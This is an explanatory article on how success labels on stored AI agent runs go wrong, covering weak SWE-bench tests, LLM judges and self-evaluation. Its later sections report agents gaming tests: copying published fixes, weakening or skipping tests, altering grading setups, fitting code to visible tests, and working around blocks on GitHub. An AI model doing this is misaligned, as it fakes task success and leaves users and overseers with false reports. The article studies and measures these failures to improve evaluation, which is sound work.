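# How success labels on stored AI agent runs can be gamed: unit tests, environment rewards, LLM judges and self-evaluation

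## How past agent runs come to be filed as successes

An AI agent is a large language model (LLM) that uses tools such as a web browser, a command line or a company's booking system to work on a task over many steps. At each step the model receives an observation, writes some reasoning and picks an action. The record of these steps for one task is called a trajectory, or run. By default an agent starts each task with no memory of earlier ones, so it can repeat its mistakes. One remedy that needs no retraining is a memory bank, which stores past runs or lessons drawn from them. When a similar task comes up, the system adds the relevant entries to the agent's prompt.

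Bad runs make bad examples, so there has to be a way to tell which runs went well. The method used is the success signal, and the result recorded on the stored run (yes or no, or a score) is the success label.

How stored runs are filtered matters a good deal to an agent's later performance. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, tested an agent that answers clinicians' questions about health records. With a fixed bank of 100 examples, it got 16.9% of tasks right. Storing every finished run lowered accuracy to 13.0%. Storing only the runs that an LLM approved raised it to 31.4%, and storing only those whose output matched the known answer raised it to 38.9%. A poor filter can also do harm. A driving agent in the same study scored 37.0% with LLM-filtered memory, compared with 40.5% with the fixed bank and 50.9% when runs were filtered by the known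 answer.

### One turn of the cycle

*Agent Workflow Memory* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2024) describes a web agent that saves reusable routines from runs judged successful. In one example, a user asks the agent to find a place on a map website. The agent clicks and types until it issues a stop action or runs out of steps. An LLM evaluator then reads the request and the run and returns 1 or 0. A run marked 0 adds nothing to memory. For a run marked 1, another LLM call extracts the routine and replaces specific details with placeholders, so that "dry cat food" becomes a slot for any product's name. The map run produces a workflow called "find a place by its name", which is added to the agent's memory.

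Later, a user asks for the zip code of a place. The agent follows the stored steps to find the place and adds a few of its own. If the evaluator returns 1 again, the longer routine becomes a workflow too. Wang and colleagues call this a snowball effect. On WebArena, a benchmark of 812 web tasks, their agent succeeded on 35.5%, against 23.5% for the best earlier agent that worked without human-written workflows. But bad routines can build up in the same way. If the evaluator was wrong about the first run, the second workflow builds on a faulty one.

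Most systems store a lesson in place of the raw run, or alongside it, because a short lesson is easier to find and leaves the new agent more room to reason. *REM* (2026), which describes a memory for coding agents, reports that one run on a software repository produces tens of thousands of tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), most of which record abandoned paths. But the lesson arrives without its evidence, so an agent that reads "sort the list before answering" cannot tell whether the run behind that advice worked.

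### The four signals

**Unit tests** are small programs that call a piece of code and compare the result with an expected value. For example, if someone asks a coding agent for a function that sorts invoices by date, a test might give the function three invoices and check their order. If all tests pass, the run counts as a success.

An **environment reward** is a score a program computes from the state of the environment after the run, or from the agent's final answer. For example, after an agent moves a customer's flight to Friday, a script compares the airline's database with the rows a correct change would have produced. For a question with a known answer, the script may only compare the agent's answer with the known one as strings.

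An **LLM judge** is a language model that reads the trajectory and decides whether the agent did the task. It is useful for tasks that have no checking program, such as finding the cheapest kettle with good reviews. Its verdict depends heavily on its instructions. In *DAEDALUS* (2026), a system that builds agent memory from self-generated tasks, the prompt requires the judge to rely on the effects visible in the run. Under this prompt, an agent's announcement that it is done is not evidence by itself, but a tool's success message is enough evidence that an action took effect.

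In **self-evaluation**, the agent that did the work judges whether it succeeded, or the same model does so in a second call. For example, an agent cleaning up a spreadsheet reports that it has removed all the duplicates, and the memory system files the run as a success based on that report.

The categories sometimes overlap. If an agent writes its own unit tests, for example, the success signal comes from tests, but its quality depends on the agent being tested.

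### What five memory systems use

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) used a different success signal for each kind of task. For questions about Wikipedia articles, the environment compared the answer with the reference. For text-based household tasks, either an LLM classified the run or a hand-written rule flagged it as failing, for example after more than 30 actions. For programming, the agent wrote up to six of its own unit tests. Reflexion's memory holds reflections on failed attempts at the current task, so the main effect of a success label is that the agent stops trying. If a failed attempt is labelled a success, the agent submits the faulty answer and writes no reflection on it.

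In *ExpeL*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2023) built an agent that applies experience from training tasks to new ones. It retrieves the successful training runs most similar to the new task and also reads general insights that an LLM has drawn from comparing runs. Each insight starts with a score of two, which the LLM votes up or down as it compares more runs, and is deleted if the score reaches zero. Zhao and colleagues say they use voting because even successful runs can be suboptimal and produce misleading insights.

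Two later systems store failures as well. *ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) sends runs marked successful to a prompt that asks why they worked, and runs marked failed to a prompt that asks what to avoid. Correct labels are just as important here, because a failed run marked successful becomes a recommended strategy. *Memento* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) stores the task, the plan and a reward of 0 or 1, and shows the planning model a mixture of successful and failed cases.

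| System | What supplies the success label | What goes into memory |
|---|---|---|
| Reflexion, by Shinn and colleagues | Varies by task: exact match with a reference answer; a hand-written rule or an LLM's verdict; self-written unit tests | Reflections on failed attempts |
| ExpeL, by Zhao and colleagues | Environment reward: exact match, household task completed in time, or purchase of an item with all the requested attributes | All training runs, plus insights; the agent retrieves only the successful runs |
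| Agent Workflow Memory, by Wang and colleagues | LLM judge in the online version; the offline version starts from annotated examples | Workflows from accepted runs only |
| ReasoningBank, by Ouyang and colleagues | Self-evaluation: an LLM judge that runs on the agent's own model | Up to three lessons per run, from successes and failures |
| Memento, by Zhou and colleagues | Binary environment reward | Task, plan and reward, for successes and failures |

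ReasoningBank (Ouyang et al.) calls its success signal "LLM-as-a-judge", but the judge uses the same underlying model as the agent, and the paper's appendix describes the judge's instructions as self-evaluation. Because web pages are long, the judge receives the agent's own reasoning in place of the observations in the recorded run, along with the final state of the page.

*Self-Designed Evaluators and Warm Memory for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) calls the learning signal "the common weak point" of such systems, most of which take it from environment success, unit tests or benchmark labels. Those signals exist because somebody built a benchmark, but an agent at work in a company usually has no reference answer to compare with. ReasoningBank and several 2026 systems are designed on the assumption that there is none. *Routed Continual Learning* (Philip, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2026) includes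 a version of ReasoningBank in which the model judges its own runs without access to the benchmark's hidden rewards. In *S3Gym* (2026), the agent's own scores determine which strategies it keeps and which it avoids.

### Mistakes, luck and exploits

A false positive is a run that is labeled a success but did not do the task as intended. The cause can be an honest mistake that the check misses, luck, or an exploit. An example from the ReasoningBank judge's instructions can illustrate all three. A user wants the top-searched items in an online shop, and the agent should sort the items by number of searches before it answers.

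Suppose the agent fails to sort the products and reports the first items on the page. The answer has the right form and names real products, so a judge that doesn't check closely accepts it. This is an ordinary mistake that a weak check missed. Shinn and colleagues point out that unit tests can fail in the same way, since a poor set of tests can pass an incorrect solution. They prefer false alarms, where a test rejects a correct solution, because the agent can still recognize that the test is wrong and leave its code unchanged.

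Now suppose the agent forgets to sort, but the page happens to list the items in the right order. The answer is correct, so in one sense the label is too, but the run is still a bad guide for next time. Nakayashiki (2026), in *Lessons from Luck*, isolated this problem with 256 invented workplaces, each offering two interchangeable tools. The better tool had worked in 80–93% of past runs and the worse one in 50–70%, so an agent that chose the worse tool still succeeded at least half the time. A model wrote a lesson from one run, and a fresh session of the same model read the lesson and chose a tool.

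The study does not settle whether lessons from lucky successes do harm. Nakayashiki measured how much more the next choice depended on the previous run's outcome when the model read a lesson than when it read an irrelevant note. For runs with the worse tool, the difference was about 0.2 percentage points. This limits how large that one effect could be, but Nakayashiki stresses that it is not evidence that such lessons are harmless. Lessons from unlucky failures clearly did harm. After the better tool failed by chance, models picked the worse tool 11.6% of the time if they read the lesson from that failure, and 0.4% if they read an irrelevant note. The conditions were also favourable, because every model could see the full log of both tools' records. An agent that retrieves a workflow from memory often has no such log.

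In the last version, the agent doesn't sort but writes that it did, and the judge accepts the claim. This is an exploit, a way of obtaining the success label without doing the intended task. In coding, an exploit could be a program that passes the tests without solving the problem they are meant to check. The term refers only to how the label was obtained and implies nothing about the agent's intent. Nobody can distinguish an exploit from a mistake or a lucky guess by the label alone.

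### Why the same grader does worse on hard tasks

How many false positives end up in memory depends on three quantities. Sensitivity, $s$, is the probability that a signal accepts a run that in truth succeeded. Leniency, $l$, is the probability that it accepts a run that in truth failed. The third quantity, $q$, describes the agent and its tasks: the share of runs that in truth succeed. Precision, the share of accepted runs that in truth succeeded, follows from these:

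$$\text{precision} = \frac{sq}{sq + l(1-q)}$$

Take a grader with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a leniency of 0.2, and give it 100 runs at different levels of difficulty.

| True success rate | Good runs accepted | Bad runs accepted | Precision | Accuracy of the grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 72 | 4 | 95% | 88% |
| 50% | 45 | 10 | 82% | 85% |
| 20% | 18 | 16 | 53% | 82% |

The grader has the same error rates in every row. About one stored success in twenty is wrong on easy tasks and nearly one in two on hard tasks, because hard tasks produce more failures for the grader to let through. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, barely changes. Judges are commonly described by their accuracy (Ouyang and colleagues report 72.7% for theirs on WebArena's shopping tasks), but it is a poor guide to how many stored successes will be wrong.

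Making the grader better at recognising good work hardly helps. In the bottom row, perfect sensitivity would raise precision only from 53% to 56%. Getting that row back to 95% would require cutting leniency from 20% to about 1.2%.

Such swings in difficulty occur within a single benchmark. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, plotted the success rate of a web agent without memory on tasks in their default order. In two of the three sequences they show, it started at around 75% and fell below 40% after the first 150 or so task numbers. That drop would take the precision of the grader above from 93% to 75% or less. The calculation holds $s$ and $l$ fixed, but they may change with difficulty in real graders, since failures on hard tasks could be easier or harder to spot. Ye and colleagues found an LLM judge's labels so noisy that they gave the memory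 system the benchmark's true scores instead.

In published results, "false positive rate" can mean two different things. Shinn and colleagues use it for the chance that a solution is wrong given that it passed the agent's own tests, which is one minus precision. They report 16.3% on MBPP, a set of Python exercises. Leniency is the share of wrong solutions that pass. The paper's other figures imply a leniency somewhere between a half and two thirds, depending on whether 77% or 80% of the solutions were right, so the tests are much worse at catching wrong solutions than the 16.3% figure makes them look.

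### Selection without intent

Exploits can build up in a memory bank even when nobody is cheating. Suppose that on hard tasks an agent stumbles into a shortcut in 5 runs out of 100, and the grader always accepts it. The other 95 runs are honest attempts with a true success rate of 20%, judged by the grader from the table. It accepts about 17 real successes, 15 failures and all 5 shortcuts. Shortcuts are therefore 5% of all runs but 13% of those filed as successes. Their share rises because the memory system stores only accepted runs, and the grader accepts shortcuts more often than honest attempts.

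Retrieving a stored run can lead the agent to repeat it. Xiong and colleagues found that when a new task closely resembles a stored one, the agent's output tends to closely resemble the stored output, including its errors. One version of Memento also uses a small neural network that learns which stored cases to retrieve. Zhou and colleagues train it to predict the probability that using a given case leads to a reward of 1. If the agent can get the reward through a shortcut, the network will rank cases that teach the shortcut near the top.

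## Unit tests that accept incorrect patches

A patch can pass every unit test and still be incorrect. Most research on how often this happens uses SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems from open-source Python projects, or one of its successors.

### How SWE-bench labels a run

Each task starts from an issue, which is a bug report or feature request. A developer later resolved the issue with a pull request, a set of changes that included a fix and tests for it. The agent gets the issue text and the code from before the fix. It edits the code, and the benchmark grades the edits, called a patch. The developer's patch is the reference fix.

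*Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (Jiang, Lo and Liu, 2025) reports that the benchmark's builders collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 projects. They ran the tests before and after each reference fix and kept the cases where the results changed consistently, leaving 2,294 tasks.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the two groups of tests that decide a run's label. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass after the issue is fixed. Pass-to-pass tests pass before and after the fix, so they catch patches that break something else. The agent sees neither group, and its run counts as a success only if the patched code passes every test in both.

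In 2024 OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 tasks to find unfair ones. It then published SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that passed the review. Most of the later studies use this set.

### Untested code and unchecked behaviour

A patch that passes the tests may still be wrong. The developers wrote their tests to confirm one particular fix and had no reason to anticipate every wrong fix an agent might try.

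Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TestJack*, express this with three sets. $B(T)$ is the behaviour that the tests check, $B(P)$ is the behaviour that the task description requires, and $B(G)$ is everything that the reference fix does. In a well-formed task, each set contains the one before it:

$$B(T) \subseteq B(P) \subseteq B(G)$$

A patch that passes the tests is guaranteed to be correct only within $B(T)$. It can still be wrong in the part of $B(P)$ outside $B(T)$, which the task requires but no test checks. The part of $B(G)$ outside $B(P)$ contains incidental choices, such as the exact wording of an error message, that another correct patch could make differently.

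Tests can miss required behaviour in two ways, which *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) calls coverage gaps and semantic blind spots. A coverage gap is code that no test runs. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a task to add a cache, a store for data that a program is likely to need again. The tests ran only the cache's error handling, so a patch could pass with a save function that saved nothing and a lookup function that always reported failure.

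In a semantic blind spot, a test runs the faulty code, but its check is too weak to reveal the error. One task in Django, a framework for building websites, passes a database password to another program through a setting that accepts only text. The reference fix converts the password to text first. The developers' test used the password "secret", which is already text, so 25 patches without the conversion passed. A password stored as a number would have revealed the error.

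Blind spots seem to be harder to remove than coverage gaps. Yu, Cao and colleagues' first batch of LLM-written tests rejected at least one previously accepted patch on 190 of the 500 tasks. Adding tests for lines that no test had run raised this to 198, and then adding tests for blind spots raised it to 251. This comparison slightly understates the value of the coverage tests, because the first batch had probably closed many coverage gaps already.

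In *Probe to Generate*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) manually examined 77 tasks with weak tests. In 56% of them, the tests tried too few inputs, and in 19% they skipped one of the code paths the fix had changed. In another 17%, the tests checked the output too loosely. One test, for example, converted a result to a plain list before comparing it, so it could not detect that the program had returned the wrong type of object. In the remaining 8%, the tests ran in a clean setup that hid problems that would have appeared on a real machine.

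A unit test can miss an error by leaving out one kind of input, as happened with a task from the charting library seaborn. The issue asks for a curve-fitting function that handles missing data in its two inputs, $x$ and $y$, and the original test has gaps in both. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports an accepted patch that dropped the missing values from each input separately, then stopped with an error if the two lengths differed. The patch failed when tested on an input with gaps in $x$ alone.

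Sometimes the tests are adequate but the benchmark misreads their results. SWE-bench reads results from a text log, and its original log reader could not handle tests that printed their name and result on different lines. In one Django task, it recorded a line of descriptive text as the name of a test. After repairing the log reader, Yu, Zhu and colleagues found 79 wrong patches in SWE-bench Verified that the original reader had accepted.

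### A fix that stops halfway

Django task 11276 is an example of how a patch can fix the visible problem and still leave the program broken. Django's `escape()` function replaces characters that have a special meaning in web pages with safe codes. The issue asks for a change in the format of its output. A second function, `urlize()`, turns web addresses in a text into links. It receives escaped text and has to reverse the codes before it can process an address.

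The reference fix therefore changes both functions. The coding agent Trae changed only `escape()`, the one the issue was about. After its patch, `escape()` writes the new format while `urlize()` still expects the old one, and some links come out wrong. The developers' tests call `escape()` and compare its output with the new format. None of them sends an escaped address through `urlize()`, so Trae's patch passes them all.

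A memory bank would store this run as a success, and an agent that retrieved it later might well learn to edit only the function named in the issue.

Li and colleagues found the gap without looking at Trae's patch. Their program, Probe, made a small harmful edit to the `urlize()` part of the reference fix. All the original tests still passed, which showed that none of them constrained that part of the fix. Probe then gave an LLM the issue, the reference fix and the damaged version, and prompted it to write a test that would tell the two versions apart. The new test runs both functions in sequence and checks the final address. The reference fix passes this test, but Trae's patch fails it.

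In SWE-bench Verified, 385 of the 500 tasks (77%) had at least one damaged version that passed every original test. That figure may be too high, because an LLM decided which edits changed the program's behaviour and could have counted some harmless ones. Probe produced usable new tests for 211 tasks, so the firmer claim is that at least 42% of the tasks had a gap that a test could demonstrate.

### How many accepted patches are wrong

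Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, examined 877 patches that three agents had produced and SWE-bench Verified had accepted. The benchmark runs only the test files that the original pull request changed. When the researchers also ran the rest of each project's tests, 7.8% of the accepted patches failed. One of these patches changed how Django encodes session data in an older format, and the existing decoding function no longer worked with the result. A test for this already existed in a file that the benchmark did not run.

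To find errors that no existing test could catch, they had an LLM try to write tests that gave different results for an accepted patch and the reference fix. It succeeded for 29.6% of the patches. A difference is not always an error, so they inspected 77 of these patches by hand. They judged 22 certainly wrong and 4 correct, and could not decide on the other 51 because the issues did not say what the program should do.

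One of the wrong patches was for a geometry library that raised an error about imaginary coordinates when creating a point that had none. The patch removed the error by turning off the check in the mode where the error occurred, so the library then accepted points that did have imaginary coordinates.

Wang, Pradel and Liu estimate from the 22 clear errors that 11.0% of all accepted patches were wrong. If all 51 undecided patches were wrong too, the share would be roughly 30%, so how strictly one reads an issue matters as much as the quality of the tests.

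Yu, Zhu and colleagues also ran LLM-written tests on accepted patches and the reference fix, and two of them reviewed each case where the results differed. They found 26 tasks in SWE-bench Verified with insufficient tests, and 15.7% of the accepted patches for those tasks were wrong. That rate applies only to the weakest tasks they could find, not to the whole benchmark. The new tests and the repaired log reader together changed the positions of 24.4% of the entries on the public leaderboard, and the former runner-up now tied with the leader for first place.

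SWE-ABS, built by Yu, Cao and colleagues, searches more aggressively for gaps in the tests. An LLM writes plausible but wrong versions of the reference fix, and three LLM judgements determine which of them are actually wrong. If a wrong version passes the tests, the system writes another test to reject it. The strengthened tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 previously accepted patches from the 30 leading agents. The top agent fell to fifth place as its score dropped from 78.8% to 62.2%.

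The table compares these results with those of Probe and TestJack on SWE-bench Verified. The leniency column gives the chance that a wrong patch passes. It is calculated from the published counts and assumes that every patch the original tests rejected was wrong.

| Study | Accepted patches examined | Share found wrong | Implied leniency | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Pradel and Liu | 877, from 3 agents | 11.0% (estimate) | 13% | 6.4 points lower on average |
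| Yu, Zhu and colleagues (UTBoost) | 584, on the 26 weakest tasks | 15.7% | – | 24.4% of entries change rank |
| Yu, Cao and colleagues (SWE-ABS) | 11,041, from 30 agents | 19.8% | 36% | 14.6 points lower on average |
| Li and colleagues (Probe) | about 3,850, from 10 agents | 8.5% | 22% | 6.6 points lower on average |
| Yao and colleagues (TestJack) | 805, from 1 agent | 7.6% | 24% | 80.5% falls to 74.4% |

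The shares differ partly because the studies examined different agents and partly because they set different standards for calling a patch wrong. SWE-ABS reports the highest share, 19.8%, and also has the clearest problem with over-strict tests. It manually identified 53 tasks with generated tests that required details specific to the reference fix, and repaired those tests before calculating the 19.8%. Excluding the 53 tasks gives 15.2%.

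Even so, each method probably misses many errors. Li and colleagues ran UTBoost and Probe on the same patches with the same model. UTBoost rejected 129 patches and Probe rejected 329, but only 14 were rejected by both.

TestJack also covers newer and harder benchmarks. An LLM agent reads each accepted patch, lists what the task description requires and looks for a requirement that the patch may violate. It then writes a test, which counts only if the reference fix passes it and the patch fails it. A second LLM agent, which does not use the reference fix to infer requirements, decides whether the task description requires the behaviour being tested. On five benchmarks, 34.4% of 4,487 accepted runs violated a requirement.

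| Benchmark | Runs that passed the original tests | Share of those found wrong | Implied leniency |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 80.5% | 7.6% | 24% |
| SkillsBench | 64.7% | 18.2% | 25% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 51.4% | 29.2% | 24% |
| DeepSWE | 45.7% | 43.5% | 27% |
| SWE-Marathon | 35.4% | 53.6% | 23% |

The share of wrong successes is seven times as high in the bottom row as in the top row, but the implied leniency is nearly the same, with about a quarter of the wrong runs accepted on every benchmark. This is the effect of difficulty described earlier. The pattern calls for some caution because the agents differed between benchmarks, and SkillsBench and SWE-Marathon together supplied only 83 accepted runs.

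DeepSWE's builders wrote its tests from scratch to avoid the weak tests that come with pull requests, so its 43.5% figure suggests that careful test-writing alone does not solve the problem. Yu, Cao and colleagues found that a harder benchmark does not necessarily have better tests. Their method lowered average scores by 16.5 points on a sample of SWE-Bench Pro, slightly more than on the easier SWE-bench Verified.

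### Tests that reject correct patches

Tests can also be too narrow and reject a patch that meets every requirement in the issue. Such a test checks for an incidental choice in the reference fix, which lies outside $B(P)$.

OpenAI describes a task in pylint, a program that checks Python code. The issue is a request to make a diagram tool take account of type hints. The developer who solved it added a function named `get_annotation`, and the tests import that function by name, although the issue doesn't mention it. An agent that solves the problem with a differently named function will fail before any test checks its result.

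Other tests check for more than the task describes. One pull request in the mathematics library SymPy fixed three separate issues, but the task describes only one. The tests cover all three, so an agent that fixes only the described issue fails.

OpenAI looked for such faults in 138 tasks from SWE-bench Verified that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks: 35.5% had tests that enforced implementation details, 18.8% had tests that checked functionality missing from the description, and 5.1% had other problems. Since OpenAI chose tasks that its model struggled with, these percentages don't apply to the whole benchmark, but they imply that at least 82 of its 500 tasks, or 16%, were still faulty after the benchmark's original review by engineers.

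These faults change which runs get a success label. If the tests require a name that the issue does not give, the agent can pass only by guessing it or already knowing it. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, its written reasoning mentioned a parameter it remembered from a later version of Django. A memory bank that stored lessons from such a run could include a detail that no user asked for.

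When tests reject a correct patch, a system that stores only successes loses a good example. The damage could be worse in a system like ReasoningBank, which also draws lessons from failures, because it would turn the correct solution into advice on what to avoid.

After its audit, OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor with 731 public tasks in several programming languages, but withdrew the recommendation a few months later. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken because their tests are too strict, their descriptions are misleading or leave out requirements, or their tests check too little. Human reviewers judged that tests checking too little were the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while OpenAI's review with AI agents put the figure at 4.1%.

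Dan and colleagues then repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks. They classified 403 of these as having a kind of defect that makes correct solutions fail, such as an unstated requirement or a faulty grading setup, and only 34 as having insufficient tests. This seems hard to reconcile with TestJack's finding that 29.2% of accepted runs on the original SWE-Bench Pro were wrong.

The findings probably differ because the two teams used different methods. Dan and colleagues had an LLM judge read failed runs and decide whether the agent or the task was at fault, which is a good way to find correct patches that the tests reject. To find untested behaviour, they compared the description, the tests and the reference fix without running anything. Yao and colleagues ran new tests on accepted patches.

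The best system now passes 99.4% of the 642 remaining tasks, which is good evidence that the tasks are solvable and that the tests rarely reject correct patches. It is weaker evidence that every accepted patch is correct. The engineers discarded almost every task they found with insufficient tests, and added a check to the tests in only one case.

### What stronger tests fix and what they break

Generated tests are good at catching patches that handle only the obvious case. When Yu, Cao and colleagues examined 100 patches that their new tests had rejected, they classed 47 as logic errors and 35 as incomplete fixes. Li and colleagues inspected 66 of Probe's rejections and considered all of them justified except one ambiguous case.

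The main danger is that generated tests turn incidental features of the reference fix into requirements. An LLM that sees the reference fix may write a test for its exact error message, and a correct patch with different wording will then fail. Writing tests from the task description alone avoids this, but the LLM may then misunderstand the task and expect the wrong result. Yao and colleagues therefore use the description to decide what to test and the reference fix to confirm the expected result.

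Probe uses a different safeguard. It rewrites the reference fix in ways that leave its behaviour unchanged, such as renaming variables or replacing one type of loop with another. A test that fails on a rewritten version must depend on how the code is written, so Probe discards it. An LLM also screens the remaining tests, and together the two filters removed 23% of the candidates. Rewriting cannot catch a test that requires a particular error message, because the message stays the same in every version. Probe relies on the LLM's judgement to catch those tests.

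Reusing tests across patches introduces other errors. Yao and colleagues tried a cheaper version of TestJack that audits a few patches per task and applies the resulting tests to all the others. It cost 85% less and found 72% of the patches that the full audit had rejected on the same three benchmarks. But the full audit had rejected only about half of the patches that the cheaper version rejected. They attribute this mainly to vague task descriptions. A test that exposes a real fault in one patch can wrongly fail another that follows a different, reasonable reading of the same description.

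Tests written in advance instead miss too many incorrect patches. On those three benchmarks, SWE-ABS found 9.9% of the patches that the full audit rejected. It strengthens each test suite before any agent's work is available to it, so the added tests are based on guesses about where agents will go wrong.

Better tests cannot settle what counts as correct if the issue is vague. One of the 51 patches that Wang, Pradel and Liu could not classify made it possible to save a chart from the plotting library Matplotlib to a file. After loading, the chart no longer had access to the object that draws it on the screen, whereas it did with the reference fix. The issue does not mention access to that object, so a test for it would enforce a requirement that the user never stated.

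The remedy in such cases is to repair the task description. Dan and colleagues added the missing requirement and gave the new text to an engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference fix. They kept the change only if that engineer's solution passed the hidden tests. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) reports a similar audit of 2,265 tasks from SWE-Gym, a collection for training coding agents. When an LLM suspects that a test is too narrow, the audit accepts this only if an agent writes an alternative fix that the tests reject. An LLM still judges whether the alternative is reasonable.

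All these methods for strengthening tests need a reference fix. Benchmarks and training collections include one for each bug, so their owners can recheck stored runs before an agent learns from them. An agent fixing a new bug has no reference fix, so it must rely on the project's existing tests, tests it writes itself, or a second check such as an LLM judge that reads the patch.

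## Passing the tests without solving the task

Unit tests check only the finished code, not how the agent arrived at it, so an agent that takes a shortcut can still earn a success label.

Some shortcuts even produce correct code. If an agent finds the developers' published fix and copies it, its patch is identical to the reference fix and passes all the same tests. Stronger tests can't detect the copying, because only the record of the run shows where the patch came from.

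A user who wants a bug gone may be glad that the agent copied a published fix, but the run makes a poor example for a memory bank. The next bug may have no published fix, and then a lesson such as "look for the original fix online" won't help an agent repair it.

### How agents get around the tests

Most coding benchmarks use bugs that developers fixed long ago, so an agent may find the fix on the web, or in the project's version history if the people who built the task left later changes in the agent's copy. NIST, the US standards agency, calls it solution contamination when an agent solves a task with information that it wouldn't have in the realistic setting that the test imitates. Some agents on SWE-bench Verified, for example, looked up newer versions of the code they were supposed to fix.

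An agent can also interfere with the grading. It might weaken a test, mark it to be skipped, replace the expected output with its own program's output, or change the settings that determine which tests run. These changes work only if the grader uses the agent's copies of the files, so restoring the originals before grading blocks the simplest versions of this exploit.

An agent can also write code that works only for the tests. Suppose a visible test checks whether a program can sort three particular invoices. A program that recognises those invoices and returns them in a fixed order will pass, but it can't sort any others.

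Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, found patches that passed the tests without solving the task in a public collection of agent runs. The collection's builders had kept each run because its patch passed the tests, and then trained a coding model on the runs. One patch skipped the exact item the test checked. Another detected the test's random numbers and returned answers from a table. LLM reviewers, whose verdicts no human checked, judged 6.9% of 873 runs from this collection to contain wrong fixes. That figure includes ordinary mistakes as well as patches like these two.

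Rajan also measured how often deliberately bad patches would pass the tests. When prompted to pass the tests without solving the issue, Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 22.4% of 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks, and the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 succeeded on 57.8%. Because the tests were the same, the difference shows that how easily a test can be exploited depends partly on the model. These figures use a loose standard, counting every passing patch that behaved differently from the reference fix. Sonnet 5.5 produced a patch that differed on an input mentioned in the issue on only 21.8% of the tasks.

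Cheating isn't always easier than solving the task, because the shortest patch that passes the tests for a small bug is often the correct one. Rajan's prompt included part of the reference fix, labelled as the answer to avoid. When Rajan left it out, 31% of Sonnet 5.5's passing "exploits" were the reference fix.

### Which shortcuts go with passing

In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Team measured how often an agent took shortcuts during training and whether those runs passed. An automated reviewer examined the commands, file edits and network requests in runs by the model Qwen-Turbo. Overall, 60.0% of the runs passed.

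The last column of the table, calculated from the other two, gives the share of each behaviour in a memory bank that stores every passing run and nothing else. The rows may overlap.

| Behaviour | Share of all runs | Pass rate | Share of passing runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code fitted to the visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% | 25.8% |
| Searching the project's local history for the fix | 21.1% | 56.6% | 19.9% |
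| Shaping the patch around how the grader might work | 8.8% | 56.4% | 8.3% |
| Altering the grading set-up | 8.3% | 41.5% | 5.7% |
| Looking up information about the fix elsewhere | 7.0% | 61.7% | 7.2% |
| Retrieving the fix itself | 4.3% | 72.3% | 5.2% |
| Altering the tests or expected outputs | 3.7% | 47.3% | 2.9% |

Most of the behaviours went with a below-average pass rate. The Qwen Team says several shortcuts were less rewarding because it had already removed later changes from the projects' histories and cut off network access for tasks that didn't need it. Retrieving the fix was the clear exception to the below-average pass rates. In one such run, the agent identified the pull request that had resolved its issue and requested the changes directly.

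Runs that retrieved the fix made up 4.32% of all runs and passed 72.34% of the time, against 59.99% for all runs. Their share of the passing runs is therefore:

$$\frac{0.0432 \times 0.7234}{0.5999} \approx 0.052$$

A rise from 4.3% to 5.2% is small, but it can compound if agents copy what they retrieve from memory. If each new round of runs contained this shortcut in the same proportion as the memory bank, and the pass rates stayed the same, the share would reach about 11% after five rounds.

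Storing only passing runs also does little to remove shortcuts that don't help a run pass. Code fitted to the visible tests appeared in 30.0% of all runs and would still appear in about 26% of the stored ones.

The pass rates can't show how much a shortcut helped, because agents may use shortcuts more on hard tasks. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) tested coding models in an environment with no answer to find, and nearly all of them searched for one anyway, mostly on the hardest problems. If Qwen-Turbo behaved similarly, the low pass rates in the table partly reflect difficult tasks, and retrieving the fix helped more than the 12-point difference suggests. Some of the behaviours can also be innocent, since developers often search a project's history to find out why code looks the way it does.

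### What monitoring changed

One of two remedies the Qwen Team tried is an LLM judge that reviews tasks before training. It explores the project, reads the tests and checks whether the instructions are clear and whether the tests match them. The second check proved harder, and the judge's best version reached an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and sensitivity) of 81% on it against human labels. Training without the rejected tasks improved results on two benchmarks and made little difference on a third.

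The quality judge removes badly designed tasks, but an agent can still copy the answer to a well-designed one. The team therefore added a behaviour monitor, which checks every training run against a list of suspicious patterns, such as opening the original pull request, and reduces the agent's reward if the run matches. After each stretch of training, an LLM agent reviews a sample of runs for new tricks, and the team adds the recurring ones to the list.

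The list needs updating because agents find workarounds. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reports that when the Qwen Team blocked certain actions on GitHub, agents tried to bypass the block with other commands.

The team trained models with and without the monitor and compared them on three versions of SWE-bench. Passes that the monitor flagged count as hacked, and the rest count as clean. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the published averages.

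| | Without monitoring | With monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Clean passes | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Hacked passes | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| All passes | 68.79% | 61.09% |
| Hacked share of all passes | 41.5% | 0.9% |

The monitored model passed fewer tests overall, so it would look worse if judged on test results alone. If a memory bank were filled with the unmonitored model's passing runs, about two in five of its examples would be hacked runs.

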